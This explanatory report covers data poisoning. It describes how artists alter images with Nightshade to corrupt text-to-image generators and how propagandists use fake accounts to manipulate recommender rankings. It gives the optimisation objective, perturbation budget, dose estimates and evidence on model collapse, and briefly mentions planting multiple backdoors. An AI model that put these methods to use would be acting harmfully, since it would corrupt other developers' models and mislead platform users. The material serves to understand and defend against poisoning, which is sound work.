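# Data poisoning of image generators and recommender systems by artists and propagandists

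## What is data poisoning, and which parts of these systems can be poisoned?

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model learns. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first known case to a 2006 attack on software that writes signatures for recognising computer worms. Some artists now poison pictures because they do not want image generators to learn from their work. Some propagandists seek a larger audience by feeding false activity to recommender systems, the software that decides which videos, posts or products a platform shows each person.

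An illustrator draws a dog and, before posting the drawing on her website, runs it through a program that changes the pixels too slightly for a visitor to notice. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduces a tool for this purpose and describes how the altered pictures affect an image generator. A company building the generator copies the picture and its caption from the web and trains its model on them. If the training data contains enough such pictures, the finished model draws a cat when someone asks for a dog.

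Suppose one operator has several hundred accounts on a video platform and uses them all to play the same political clip to the end, like it and share it. The platform records this activity as it does everyone's. Its recommender learns from those records and starts to offer the clip to people who never searched for it.

The illustrator and the operator both submit data through channels open to everybody, without breaking into anything, and both rely on a company that learns from more strangers than it can check by hand. This is hard for recommenders to avoid because, as *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains, they need clicks and ratings from a large public to make good recommendations, and that openness exposes them to manipulation. The drawing has no effect until somebody trains a model on it, whereas the clip may rise in the recommendations without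 any training if the platform simply counts views.

### Kinds of poisoning

An attacker can also fool a model after it has been trained, which NIST calls evasion. For example, someone might alter a photograph of a dog so that a program that sorts dogs from cats labels it "cat". The program itself is unchanged and still recognises other dogs. Poisoning happens earlier and changes the model, so it affects people who never encounter the attacker's file. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an online shop. Tampering with one product listing or one customer's browsing history distorts recommendations for a session, while forged purchase records in the training data distort them for many customers over a long period.

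Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, write the attacker's task as two nested problems. Slightly simplified, the same form fits image generators:

$$\max_{D_M} L_{\text{attack}}(D, D_M, \Theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} L_{\text{train}}(\Theta; D, D_M)$$

Here $D$ is the genuine data, $D_M$ is the data the attacker adds, and $\Theta^*$ is the set of parameters produced by training on both. The developer solves the inner problem, usually without knowing that $D_M$ is there. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing $D_M$ so that the trained model scores well on $L_{\text{attack}}$, which measures the attack's success. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input, and $\Theta^*$ stays fixed. Attackers rarely have the real model, so they develop the attack on a substitute. Shan and colleagues,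 for example, assume that the artist has a copy of an open generator such as Stable Diffusion.

In label poisoning, also called dirty-label poisoning, the attacker pairs an unaltered input with a false label, such as a photograph of a cat with the caption "dog". In feature poisoning, or clean-label poisoning, a photograph of a dog keeps its true caption, "dog", but a perturbation, a small computed change to the pixels, makes the model extract features that belong to cats. An attacker who doesn't control the labels may have to use this second method. NIST gives the example of malware databases, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus software labels it. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, rates clean-label attacks as stealthier because every example matches its label. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a class of attacks that alter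 both input and label or fabricate the whole example.

Attacks can also be targeted or indiscriminate. A targeted attack changes specific responses, so that prompts for a dog produce cats but other prompts work normally. An indiscriminate attack tries to spoil the model in general, for example by shuffling the captions on images of all kinds. According to NIST, a developer's routine accuracy tests usually reveal general damage, but targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. For recommenders, Wang and colleagues associate indiscriminate attacks with rivals of the platform and targeted ones with sellers who want to promote or demote particular items. A propagandist trying to spread a clip has the same aim as a seller promoting an item.

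### Training a text-to-image generator

A text-to-image generator learns from pairs of pictures and captions, most of them from the web. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) documented the collection from which Stable Diffusion's training data came. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt text, the HTML text that stands in for a picture when it fails to load, and used that text as the caption. Whoever writes the web page therefore writes the caption, and captions can be poor even without malice. For example, a search of the collection for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset brings up a picture captioned "sun snow dog".

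Schuhmann and colleagues then filtered the pairs using CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers in a common space. The cosine of the angle between the lists, known as CLIP similarity, measures how well the text matches the picture. They dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion candidates and left just under 6 billion. They wanted to remove noise, but the filter can also remove some poisoned pairs. A picture of a cat with the caption "dog" would tend to score low, and Shan and colleagues concede that plain mislabelling is easy to detect. An altered picture of a dog with a true caption is more likely to pass.

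LAION-5B lists the web addresses of pictures but does not contain the pictures, which gives attackers another way to poison it. Earlier work that *SAGE* cites found that an attacker could have bought expired web domains still listed in LAION-400M, a smaller collection of the same kind, and so controlled 0.01 percent of it, or about 40,000 image-text pairs.

Newer pipelines filter more strictly and rely less on web captions. *Mage-Flow* (Microsoft Mage Team, 2026) started with about 10 billion raw image-caption pairs and kept 1.3 billion after filtering for resolution, blur, watermarks, visual appeal and near-duplicates. A vision-language model then wrote new captions for the remaining images at several levels of detail. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) adds a check in which a model compares captions with their images and discards those that mention things the image does not show. When a model writes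 the captions, the person who posts an image no longer controls its label, so simple label poisoning is much less effective. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) still uses some web captions, though. It keeps those with high CLIP scores and picks at random between them and machine-written ones.

The picture also changes form before the generator learns from it. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that Stable Diffusion is based on, in which an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses a picture $x$ into a latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, a much smaller grid of numbers. The encoder in *Mage-Flow* shrinks each side 16-fold, so a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with 128 numbers in each. The generator learns from $z$ rather than from the pixels. This makes feature poisoning possible,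 because two pictures that look alike to a person can have quite different latents.

Training then adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the latent, in an amount that depends on a step number $t$, and a network $\epsilon_\theta$ has to predict that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$ and the caption $y$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

The term $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the caption after a text encoder has turned it into vectors, roughly one per word. A network that predicts noise well can make pictures by starting from pure noise and a prompt and removing the predicted noise step by step. A decoder then turns the result into pixels.

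The words enter the network through cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each location in the picture supplies a query (a row of $Q$), and each word supplies a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$). The product $QK^T$ scores every location against every word, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query or key, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax turns each location's scores into shares that add up to one, and the location receives a blend of the words' values in those proportions. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) treats the shares as maps. For the prompt "a dog on a red sofa", they show which patches of the picture draw mainly on "dog" and which on "sofa".

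Training adjusts the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, along with the rest of the network, until the word "dog" produces corrections that suit the latents paired with it in the training data. If enough of those latents resemble cats, the corrections will move the image toward a cat. The illustrator wants to create this false link between the word "dog" and images of cats.

A poisoner cannot reach every component. *Mage-Flow* uses a frozen, ready-made text encoder and an image encoder trained in a separate run, so poisoned image-text pairs in the main collection would affect only the denoising network. That network has no separate cross-attention, since words and image patches attend to each other in one sequence, but it still has to learn from the pairs which words go with which shapes.

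Developers also train models in stages, and the effect of poison depends on which stage it enters. Pretraining starts from scratch on the whole collection. Continued training updates an existing model with newly collected data. Shan and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were all trained this way from earlier versions. Fine-tuning adapts a model with a smaller, selected set. Later stages tend to use less data and have stricter entry requirements. In *Mage-Flow*, pretraining used 1.2 billion pairs, then 600 million, then 300 million, and fine-tuning used 150 million. In *SeFi-Image* (2026), a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning used a mixture of just 9 million pairs, and fine-tuning required much stricter quality scores.

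Style mimicry requires only a small training set. Someone fine-tunes a generator on 10 to 20 works by one artist to imitate her. Developers of tools that protect against mimicry can assume that most of those works carry a perturbation. Someone attacking a general model can't assume this, because a hundred altered pictures are a tiny share of a billion image-caption pairs, though they are a larger share of the pairs that mention a given word.

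### Training a recommender

A recommender learns from interaction data, which records users' views, clicks, ratings, skips and shares, and often from the text and images of the items as well. Wang and colleagues explain that the system uses this data to learn a compact representation of each user and each item, from which it predicts what the user might want. *From Sessions to Serving* (2026) describes a common form, the two-tower model. One network turns a user's recent and longer-term behaviour into a vector, a second network turns each piece of content into a vector of the same length, and the system compares the two by cosine similarity. CLIP uses the same measure to compare images with captions.

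A platform with millions of items cannot carefully evaluate every item for every user, so it works in steps. Retrieval fetches the items whose vectors are nearest to the user's. *OneMall* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the shopping recommender at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, gives the example of retrieving 1,000 items based on a user's latest 100 interactions. Ranking then estimates the probability that the user will click on each candidate, buy it and so on, and combines these estimates into one score that sets the order.

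*TGR* (2026) calls this cascade the industry's common design of the past decade. The published code for X's For You feed, *x-algorithm* (xAI, 2026), also runs retrieval and then ranking. Engineers have begun to merge the steps, as in ByteDance's *OneTrans-V2* (2026), where one network does the work of the whole cascade. That network still learns from recorded behaviour, so false records can still poison it.

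The recommender also helps produce its own training data. Zhang and colleagues write that at Kuaishou, each showing of an item to a user becomes a training example, which combines facts about the user and the item with what the user did. An item that nobody sees yields no examples, but if fake accounts boost it, real people see it and their genuine views go into later training. In principle, a short push can therefore start a longer rise, though much depends on the real audience, because if people skip the item, their skips go into the data too.

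### Features, labels and counts

The terms "feature" and "label" come from classifiers, which take in a picture and output a label. An image generator does the reverse, producing a picture from a caption, but researchers still call the caption the label and say the picture carries the features. Here the two are easy to tell apart because they are stored in separate files or fields and often come from different people or programs.

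In a recommender, an item's text and images and a user's viewing history are features, and the click or rating is the label. A propagandist who rewrites a headline to catch a certain audience alters a feature, while one who has a fake account click on the story supplies a false label. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues describe, however, a fake click is both. It is the label of today's example, and tomorrow it appears in the list of the user's latest clicks, which is a feature of that account's next example. Fake clicks therefore fit the invented examples in Zhao and colleagues' classification better than they fit altered features or false labels alone. Invented examples include fake-profile injection, the addition of made-up users whose recorded behaviour promotes or demotes chosen items.

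A recommender's output can also be manipulated without changing the trained model. Platforms use counts and rates to select and order items, and inflating those numbers is called ranking-signal manipulation. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) describes a simulated platform whose rules illustrate the mechanism. A new video first gets 200 to 500 impressions with a random audience. If its engagement rate exceeds 15 percent, it enters the general pool, and at more than 100 interactions an hour it enters a viral pool for distribution to everyone. After 400 impressions, 61 interactions are enough to pass the first threshold, whether they come from enthusiasts or from one operator's accounts.

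Live platforms may rely less on raw counts. X ranks posts by predicted probabilities of engagement rather than hand-made features, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), a trade-press report on the January code release. If so, fake activity there would have to work largely by changing what the model learns or which posts reach the ranking step. Memory-based recommenders, as Nguyen and colleagues describe them, have no explicit model. They search stored histories for people similar to the user and recommend what those people liked, so a false history can change recommendations without any training run.

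When a clip rises in the rankings after a coordinated campaign, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the recommender model was poisoned or the view count was inflated. The difference matters to the platform because deleting the fake views corrects the count immediately, but a model already trained on them remains affected until engineers retrain or correct it.

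## How does an artist make an image that teaches a generator the wrong thing?

Shan and colleagues argue that a few hundred bad pictures can affect Stable Diffusion, even though its developers trained it on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. If an illustrator wants to corrupt the word "dog", her pictures compete mainly with others captioned with that word, and most words have surprisingly few. This is called concept sparsity.

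They measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B that developers like to train on because its pictures score well for visual appeal. It holds about 600 million captioned pictures, and the captions contain 22,833 different English words. More than 92 percent of those words each appear in the captions of fewer than 240,000 pictures (0.04 percent). Words that people often type into image generators are not much more common. "Dragon" appears with about 290,000 pictures (0.049 percent) and "alien" with about 52,000 (0.0087 percent).

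A count of single words misses some relevant pictures, since those captioned "puppy" or "terrier" also teach a model what dogs look like. Shan and colleagues therefore counted again with related words included. They turned each word into a vector with CLIP's text encoder and treated two words as related if their vectors were less than 4.8 apart, a threshold they took from the distances between known synonyms. Even on this wider count, more than 92 percent of the concepts each had under 0.2 percent of the pictures, or fewer than 1.2 million.

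### Mislabelled pictures as a baseline

The simplest method is label poisoning. Shan and colleagues took captions that mention the poisoned concept, the word whose meaning the attacker wants to corrupt, and paired them with ordinary pictures of a destination concept, which the attacker wants the model to draw instead. They then trained generators on a mixture of these pairs and clean ones.

The researchers used four generators. They trained LD-CC, a small latent diffusion model, from scratch on a million clean image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web pictures. Developers had already pretrained the other three (Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd) on roughly 600 million pairs or more each, and the researchers only continued the training, with 100,000 clean pairs plus the poison. They attacked 121 concepts: 91 everyday objects, such as dogs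 and boats, and 30 art styles, such as cubism and anime.

A classifier built on CLIP assigned each generated picture to one of the 121 concepts, and the attack counted as a success if that concept differed from the one in the prompt. In a separate study, 185 people rated on a five-point scale how accurately the prompt described the picture, and the two lowest ratings counted as success. Both measures favor the attacker, because an attack meant to turn dogs into cats succeeds even if the picture shows neither. Unpoisoned models also fail the classifier's test up to 8 percent of the time.

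LD-CC's training data had an average of 2,260 clean pictures for each concept and those related to it. Adding 500 mislabelled pictures gave a success rate of 77 percent according to the classifier and 82 percent according to human raters. Adding 1,000 raised these rates to 92 and 98 percent. The three large models were only a little harder to corrupt, even though their pretraining data had nearly a million relevant pictures per concept. For these models, 750 mislabelled pictures gave a success rate of about 85 percent, and 1,000 gave more than 90 percent. Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style covers the whole picture and an object only part of it.

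The plain attack works, but an artist would have trouble using it. She would have to publish a thousand pictures of cats captioned "dog", which is a lot for one person. The wrong captions would also spoil her own website and be easy for a filter to catch.

### How Nightshade alters a picture

Nightshade makes each poisoned picture more effective and hides the false content from viewers. It achieves the first aim mainly by using consistent examples, which all push the model in nearly the same direction. If an attacker instead paired ordinary captions about dogs with ordinary photographs of cats, the captions would mention many things besides the dog, and the photographs would differ in pose, lighting and background. Much of what the model learned from one pair would have nothing to do with dogs or cats, or would cancel what it learned from another.

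The attacker starts with a collection of captioned pictures that involve dogs. She ranks the captions by how close their CLIP text vectors are to the vector for the word "dog" and takes her examples from the top of the list. A caption like "a photo of a dog" would rank far above one about a family picnic with a dog in the background.

Next she makes one anchor image of the destination concept for each caption she has chosen. She asks a generator she has access to for "a photo of a cat", or for "a painting in the style of" something if the destination is a style. The results tend to be typical cats, centred and easy to recognise.

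She then alters the real picture of the dog so that its features approach those of the anchor. For a dog picture $x_t$ and an anchor $x^a$, the program looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(F(x_t+\delta),\, F(x^a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < p$$

$F$ is the image feature extractor of the attacker's generator, such as its image encoder. $D$ is the distance between two sets of features. The size of the perturbation, $|\delta|$, has to stay below the perturbation budget $p$.

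Nightshade measures that size with LPIPS, which runs two pictures through a neural network and compares the results. It predicts how different the pictures look to people much better than a count of changed pixels would, and two identical pictures score zero. In practice the program folds the limit into a single quantity that it can minimise step by step:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert F(x_t+\delta) - F(x^a)\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \cdot \max\big(\text{LPIPS}(x_t,\, x_t+\delta) - p,\; 0\big)$$

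The first term is the squared distance between the features of the altered dog and those of the cat. The second is zero while the change stays within the budget $p$ and grows once the change exceeds it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the excess counts. At each step the program works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, shifts the pixels to lower it, and repeats. Shan and colleagues set $p$ to 0.07 and ran 500 steps, which took about a minute and a half per picture on one graphics card.

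The altered picture still looks like a dog, but its latent now lies closer to a cat's. The match is imperfect because the program hits its limit on how much it may change the picture before the dog's latent reaches the cat's.

An illustrator who wants to protect a finished drawing can't follow the recipe exactly. She has no collection to choose from, and her drawing may have several subjects, such as a dog, a child and a garden. She can still write a caption that puts the dog first, but her drawing may poison a model less effectively than the images selected for the experiments.

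### What the altered pictures did

Shan and colleagues tested these pictures on the same four generators and 121 concepts. The attack succeeded 70 to 80 percent of the time with 50 poisoned pictures per concept, and more than 84 percent of the time with 200. With 100, SDXL drew the destination concept for most prompts, whereas the simple attack had needed about 1,000. Many of the generated images that still passed as correct were poor, such as a dog with six legs. Human raters found only 40 percent of the supposedly correct images usable when the training data contained 25 poisoned pictures, and only 20 percent when it contained 50.

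Some of the same researchers later studied what a poisoned model had learned. In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20,000 text-image pairs, 200 of which linked the word "bird" to chandeliers. They asked the model for "a photo of bird" and used its cross-attention to map which parts of the picture drew on that word. The map showed a chandelier. Another copy of the model, trained to link "fish" to bicycles instead, produced an ordinary bird with an ordinary map, so the damage was confined to the link between the poisoned word and its pictures.

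An artist usually doesn't know which generator will train on her work. Shan and colleagues therefore computed the perturbations with one of the four models and trained another on the perturbed images, and the attack still succeeded more than 72 percent of the time. Parts that the models share may explain some of this success. Ding and colleagues note that the Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 models all use the same image encoder, and that SDXL's encoder has the same architecture with retrained weights. A generator with a quite different encoder would be a harder test.

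The false link also lasted after Shan and colleagues trained a poisoned model on another 200,000 clean pictures, when the attack still succeeded about 84 percent of the time. Diluting the poison with later updates would therefore take a lot of clean data, particularly for words that rarely appear in it.

The Nightshade paper also tests ways to filter out the poison. A developer can run each training pair through a clean model and drop those with an unusually high loss, which should include the false pairs. This lowered the attack's success by less than 5 percent because enough poisoned pictures got through. Filtering by how well the caption matches the picture worked well against mislabelled pictures but much less well against Nightshade's.

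Ding and colleagues found much the same when they compared the CLIP scores of clean and altered pairs. To remove half of the altered pairs, a developer would have to discard 21 percent of the clean ones. They take this to mean that the filter is of little use, though a developer with billions of pairs might accept that loss. The filter would lower the ratio of altered to clean pairs by about 37 percent, which could matter when the attacker has barely enough pictures for the attack to work.

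A program that looks for the perturbation itself does far better, and *LightShed* detected 99.98 percent of Nightshade's pictures. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, found part of the reason, which is that the perturbations are regular patterns that follow the content of the picture, unlike random noise. Inside the detection model they studied, altered pictures still grouped by what they showed, with a smaller division by the protection used. That is compatible with Nightshade's method, which only has to shift a picture in the features that a generator trains on.

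### How many pictures an attack needs

The 100 poisoned pictures that succeeded against SDXL were added during an update of 100,000 pictures, not during pretraining on 600 million. If those 100,000 were a random sample of LAION-Aesthetic, a word that appears with 0.04 percent of pictures would come with only about 40 of them. The poisoned pictures would outnumber the clean ones for that word by more than two to one, although clean pictures for related words would weaken the poison somewhat. The poison also had to override what the model had learned about dogs in pretraining, and it evidently did so quite easily.

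A better guide to the dose comes from LD-CC, where the clean and poisoned pictures went in together from the start. Shan and colleagues varied the amount of clean data and found that the attack worked when the poison amounted to about 2 percent of the clean pictures for the concept and its relatives. For the average concept in LD-CC, with 2,260 clean pictures, that makes

$$0.02 \times 2{,}260 \approx 45$$

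One busy illustrator could supply 45 pictures. At the same ratio of 2 percent, a concept with 240,000 clean pictures would need 4,800 poisoned ones, and a concept with 600,000, or 0.1 percent of LAION-Aesthetic, would need 12,000. Both figures are extrapolated from a small model trained from scratch on a million pairs, and nobody has checked whether the ratio holds for a model hundreds of times larger.

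If it does, the attack needs a group. Several thousand artists who each posted a picture or two of a dog could reach 4,800, provided they all used the tool and chose the same target concept. Each attack in the experiments had a single target, and if one artist's pictures teach the generator to draw dogs as cats and another's teach it to draw them as chandeliers, they may partly work against each other.

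The artists would also have to post more poisoned pictures than the training set needs, because filtering would remove some of them. If the filter were as strict as LAION-5B's, which removed about 90 percent of candidates, they would have to post about 48,000 pictures to get 4,800 into the training set. The true number may be much lower, because professional artwork with sensible captions would probably survive filtering more often than the average web image.

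Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, call it impractical to assume that an attacker can manipulate massive public datasets, and they name Nightshade among the attacks that rely on this assumption. They focus instead on an attacker who wants to poison the small add-on files that hobbyists share to customise a generator. Their objection is fair for common words but weaker for the name of a minor style or an invented character, which may have only a few hundred pictures on the web, many of them by the person who wants to protect it.

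### Spread to related words

The false link created by poisoning one word spreads to related words. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog", the model also went wrong on "puppy" and "husky", although no poisoned caption had to contain either word. This makes it harder for a developer to repair a poisoned model by watching a few important words.

Because the text encoder turns words with similar meanings into similar vectors, once training has changed the cross-attention matrices so that the vector for "dog" produces a cat, nearby vectors produce nearly the same result.

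Shan and colleagues used the distance between each word's CLIP vector and that of the poisoned word to measure how far the attack spread to other words. With 200 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded on 96 percent of prompts for the poisoned word itself. The rate was 94 percent for words within a distance of 3, 79 percent for those between 3 and 6, and 36 percent for those between 6 and 9. Nearly all of the tested words lay beyond 9, where the rate was 5 percent, about the same as a clean model's error rate.

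The poison also affects related prompts that aren't synonyms. After an attack on "fantasy art", the model failed on prompts for a dragon, for a castle in *The Lord of the Rings* and for a painting by Michael Whelan, an illustrator known for fantasy covers. A prompt for a chair still worked. An artist could therefore gain some protection from the poison of others who work in the same genre, even if no poisoned caption includes her name.

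Attacks on unrelated words can work in the same model. When Shan and colleagues poisoned both "dog" and "fantasy art", a prompt that combined them produced a picture with both of the concepts the attacks had substituted.

### Collapse when many words are poisoned

With enough separate attacks, the model stops working even for words that nobody has attacked. Shan and colleagues poisoned more and more concepts in SDXL and scored the resulting models on general prompts. They used CLIP to measure how well each picture matched its prompt (higher is better) and FID to compare the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better).

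The clean SDXL model had a match of 0.33 and an FID of 15.0. With 100 poisoned concepts, these worsened to 0.27 and 28.5. With 250, they were 0.24 and 39.6, worse than the 0.26 and 35.5 of AttnGAN, an older generator from 2017. With 500, they were 0.21 and 47.4, hardly better than the 0.20 and 49.4 of random noise.

This result gives Nightshade most of its force as a deterrent. Shan and colleagues propose using the tool against companies that scrape pictures after the owner has asked them not to. One corrupted word does such a company little harm. But if artists working independently each poison a few words, the combined effect could make a scraped collection worse than useless, giving the company a reason to pay for clean data instead.

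Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment in several forms. They usually fine-tuned a model on 50,000 pairs, with 40 poisoned pairs for each attacked concept, and then asked for pictures of 1,000 common things, at least half of which they had not attacked. They counted a picture as usable if it matched the prompt and passed a threshold for visual quality. The table gives the percentage of usable pictures.

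| Model and type of poison | No poison | 100 concepts | 250 concepts | 500 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, mislabelled pictures | 88.4 | 57.6 | 41.6 | 35.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, altered pictures | 88.4 | 66.3 | 55.2 | 47.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, mislabelled pictures | 89.1 | 18.1 | 17.0 | 11.6 |
| SDXL, mislabelled pictures | 87.7 | 49.5 | 45.6 | 38.4 |
| Small model trained from scratch, mislabelled pictures | 72.8 | 52.2 | 46.8 | 47.8 |

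Stable Diffusion 2.1 did worst, and many of its pictures were a single block of colour. Ding and colleagues suspect the cause is its decoder, which its developers had tuned on high-quality pictures and which may have no sensible output for the muddled latents of a damaged model. Attacks on rarer words did about as much harm as attacks on common ones.

Altered pictures did less damage than mislabelled ones here, even though Shan and colleagues found that Nightshade needs a tenth as many pictures as the simple attack. Shan and colleagues used ordinary pictures in their simple attack, whereas Ding and colleagues generated their mislabelled pictures with prompts such as "a photo of chandelier", just as Nightshade generates its anchors. This suggests that Nightshade is potent because of its choice of typical captions and anchors. The perturbation lets the pictures pass as genuine but seems to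 weaken the attack somewhat.

Poisoned pairs make up a large share of the training data in these experiments. Ding and colleagues describe 40 pairs per concept as a weak attack, but across 500 concepts that comes to 20,000 pairs, or 40 percent of the training data. The share is 20 percent for 250 concepts and 8 percent for 100. It is hard to imagine a web-scale collection with anything like that much poison. Even a late training stage with 9 million pairs, like the one in *SeFi-Image*, would need 720,000 poisoned pairs to reach 8 percent. The experiments don't settle whether a much smaller share would do the same harm if it were spread over many thousands of words.

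### Why a model collapses

A model that has learned "dog means cat" draws cats when asked for dogs, but a model with 500 such false links also fails to draw a seashell, even though all the seashells in its training data were correct. In these collapsed models, Ding and colleagues found that the attention map for "seashell" had become scattered noise. For prompts with two objects, such as a book under a clock, the maps for the two words looked nearly alike, as if the model could no longer distinguish the words.

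They explain this by treating training as an attempt to line up two maps. On one, every caption is a point, and captions of similar meaning lie close together. On the other, every picture is a point, and similar pictures lie close together. The model has to find the picture region that belongs to each caption, and the training pairs tell it which points go together. How hard this is depends on a quantity they call alignment difficulty. For a training set $T$ of $N$ pairs, each with a picture $x_i$ and a caption $y_i$, it is

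$$AD(T) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i} D_{\text{img:txt}}(x_i, y_i) + \frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\big|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k) - D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\big|$$

$D_{\text{img:txt}}$ is the distance between a picture and its own caption, so the first sum is large when captions don't fit their pictures. $D_{\text{img}}$ is the distance between two pictures, and $D_{\text{txt}}$ is the distance between their captions. The second sum is large when similar captions belong to very different pictures, or the reverse. For instance, "dog" might be paired with pictures of cats and "puppy" with pictures of chandeliers. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the sums, and Ding and colleagues used 0.8. They calculated all three distances with CLIP.

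Poisoning one concept barely changes the total difficulty. If the poisoned pairs make up a share $\rho$ of the data, the difficulty rises by at most about $\alpha\rho$, which is 0.008 when $\rho$ is 1 percent. The model can learn the false link as easily as it would have learned the true one, and its other links don't change. This agrees with the experiment in which "bird" produced chandeliers and other words still worked.

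The model has more difficulty learning as more concepts are poisoned. The word "dog" is now paired with pictures of both dogs and cats, "cat" is paired with pictures of both cats and boats, and related concepts add further conflicts. Ding and colleagues propose that beyond some point the model lacks the capacity to learn so many conflicting links and learns a weighted average of them instead. The average of a dog, a cat and a boat in latent space may not correspond to a picture of anything. Because all words share the same matrices, the poisoning also affects images of unrelated concepts, such as seashells.

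Ding and colleagues prove that, if the clean concepts are well separated, there is a way to choose the poison so that the difficulty increases with the number of poisoned concepts. They conjecture that a large enough difficulty makes the model collapse. Their experiments support this, but they can't calculate the threshold.

In the experiments, the difficulty and the damage rose together. Poisoning 500 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with mislabelled pictures raised the difficulty from 0.441 to 0.592 and reduced the share of generated pictures that matched the prompt from 90 to 36 percent. Almost all of the increase in difficulty came from the first sum, while the second shrank slightly. The measured difficulty is therefore close to a plain average of how badly the captions fit, and the part of the theory about conflicts between neighbouring words has less direct support.

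The measure also does poorly at comparing the two types of poison. Altered pictures for 500 concepts gave a difficulty of 0.465, and 57 percent of generated pictures still matched their prompts. Mislabelled pictures for 100 concepts gave a slightly higher difficulty, 0.470, yet 65 percent matched. This is probably because CLIP still recognises an altered dog as a dog, while the generator trains on a latent that resembles a cat's. The calculation would then understate the conflict in the generator's training data.

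Tests on two smaller collections of labelled pictures help check whether capacity matters. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and a generator trained on it could apparently learn all the links, true and false. When Ding and colleagues poisoned eight of the classes, it still drew the other two correctly 87 percent of the time. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy on unpoisoned classes fell from 74 percent to 57 percent with 50 poisoned classes and to 19 percent with 100. The drop to 19 percent is less surprising because the fine-tuning data covered only 100 classes, so every pair in it was false.

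A collapsed model is hard to repair. Ding and colleagues took a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in which 57 percent of pictures still matched their prompts and trained it further on clean pairs. The figure rose to 70 percent after 10,000 pairs but only to 73 percent after 30,000, far below the original 90. They conclude that a developer would do better to go back to a copy saved before the poisoned update. Most developers keep such copies, and a model that draws noise would be unlikely to pass their tests, so the harm would mainly be a wasted training run and the work of finding clean data for the next one. A model with only one corrupted word, however, might well be released without anyone noticing the fault.

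Other researchers have begun to use this account of conflicting links to study *backdoors*, which are hidden responses that a model gives only when a prompt contains a trigger. An attacker may want to plant several at once, and *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) looks for a way to do this without causing the collapse, so that the planted responses work and the rest of the model stays usable. For the artists, however, a ruined model may be the best result they could hope for.

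### Replications and newer models

Nobody outside the University of Chicago group that built Nightshade appears to have published a replication of its main results. Ding and colleagues confirm the collapse on more models and datasets, but they belong to the same group and used the same code to alter the pictures. Martin and colleagues, who work elsewhere, examined the perturbations but did not train a generator on them.

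Hobbyists have reported failures. *Glaze and the Effectiveness of Anti-AI Methods for Diffusion Models*, an undated post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, claims that pictures altered with Nightshade didn't harm LoRAs, small add-on files that people train on a few pictures while the main model stays fixed. The post gives no data, and it describes Nightshade as an attack on captioning software, which doesn't match the published method. The observation may still be right, because Shan and colleagues designed Nightshade for use against companies that update a whole model, which is quite different from training a LoRA on a handful of pictures.

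The age of the tested models is a more serious limitation. They date from 2022 and 2023, and SDXL, one of the newest, still has a separate cross-attention step and an image encoder of the same design as the first Stable Diffusion. *Mage-Flow* differs in both respects. False pairs should in principle mislead such a model too, but a perturbation computed on an old encoder might not move a picture toward a cat in the new one. An artist with an out-of-date tool might then be posting only slightly blemished pictures of dogs. Machine-written captions add a further obstacle, because the captioning model must still label the altered picture "dog" for the attack to work.

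The large models were also poisoned only through updates of about 100,000 pictures or fewer. A company that trains from scratch on a billion image-caption pairs, or continues training on hundreds of millions, uses far more clean examples of each word than those updates did. The 2 percent ratio is the only measured guide to poisoning at that scale, and it comes from the smallest of the four models. Testing this directly would require training a large current generator with and without the poison, which few groups outside the major companies could afford.

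## Does poisoning still work when a machine writes the captions?

Most developers who describe their training data now use a captioning model, a vision-language model that writes a description of each picture, instead of relying on the captions people write on web pages. Betker, Goh and colleagues explain in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* why OpenAI did this for its generator DALL-E 3. Alt text tends to leave out the background, colours and number of objects, and sometimes it doesn't describe the picture at all. For example, a photograph of a quilt with an iron on it came with the text "is he finished...just about!"

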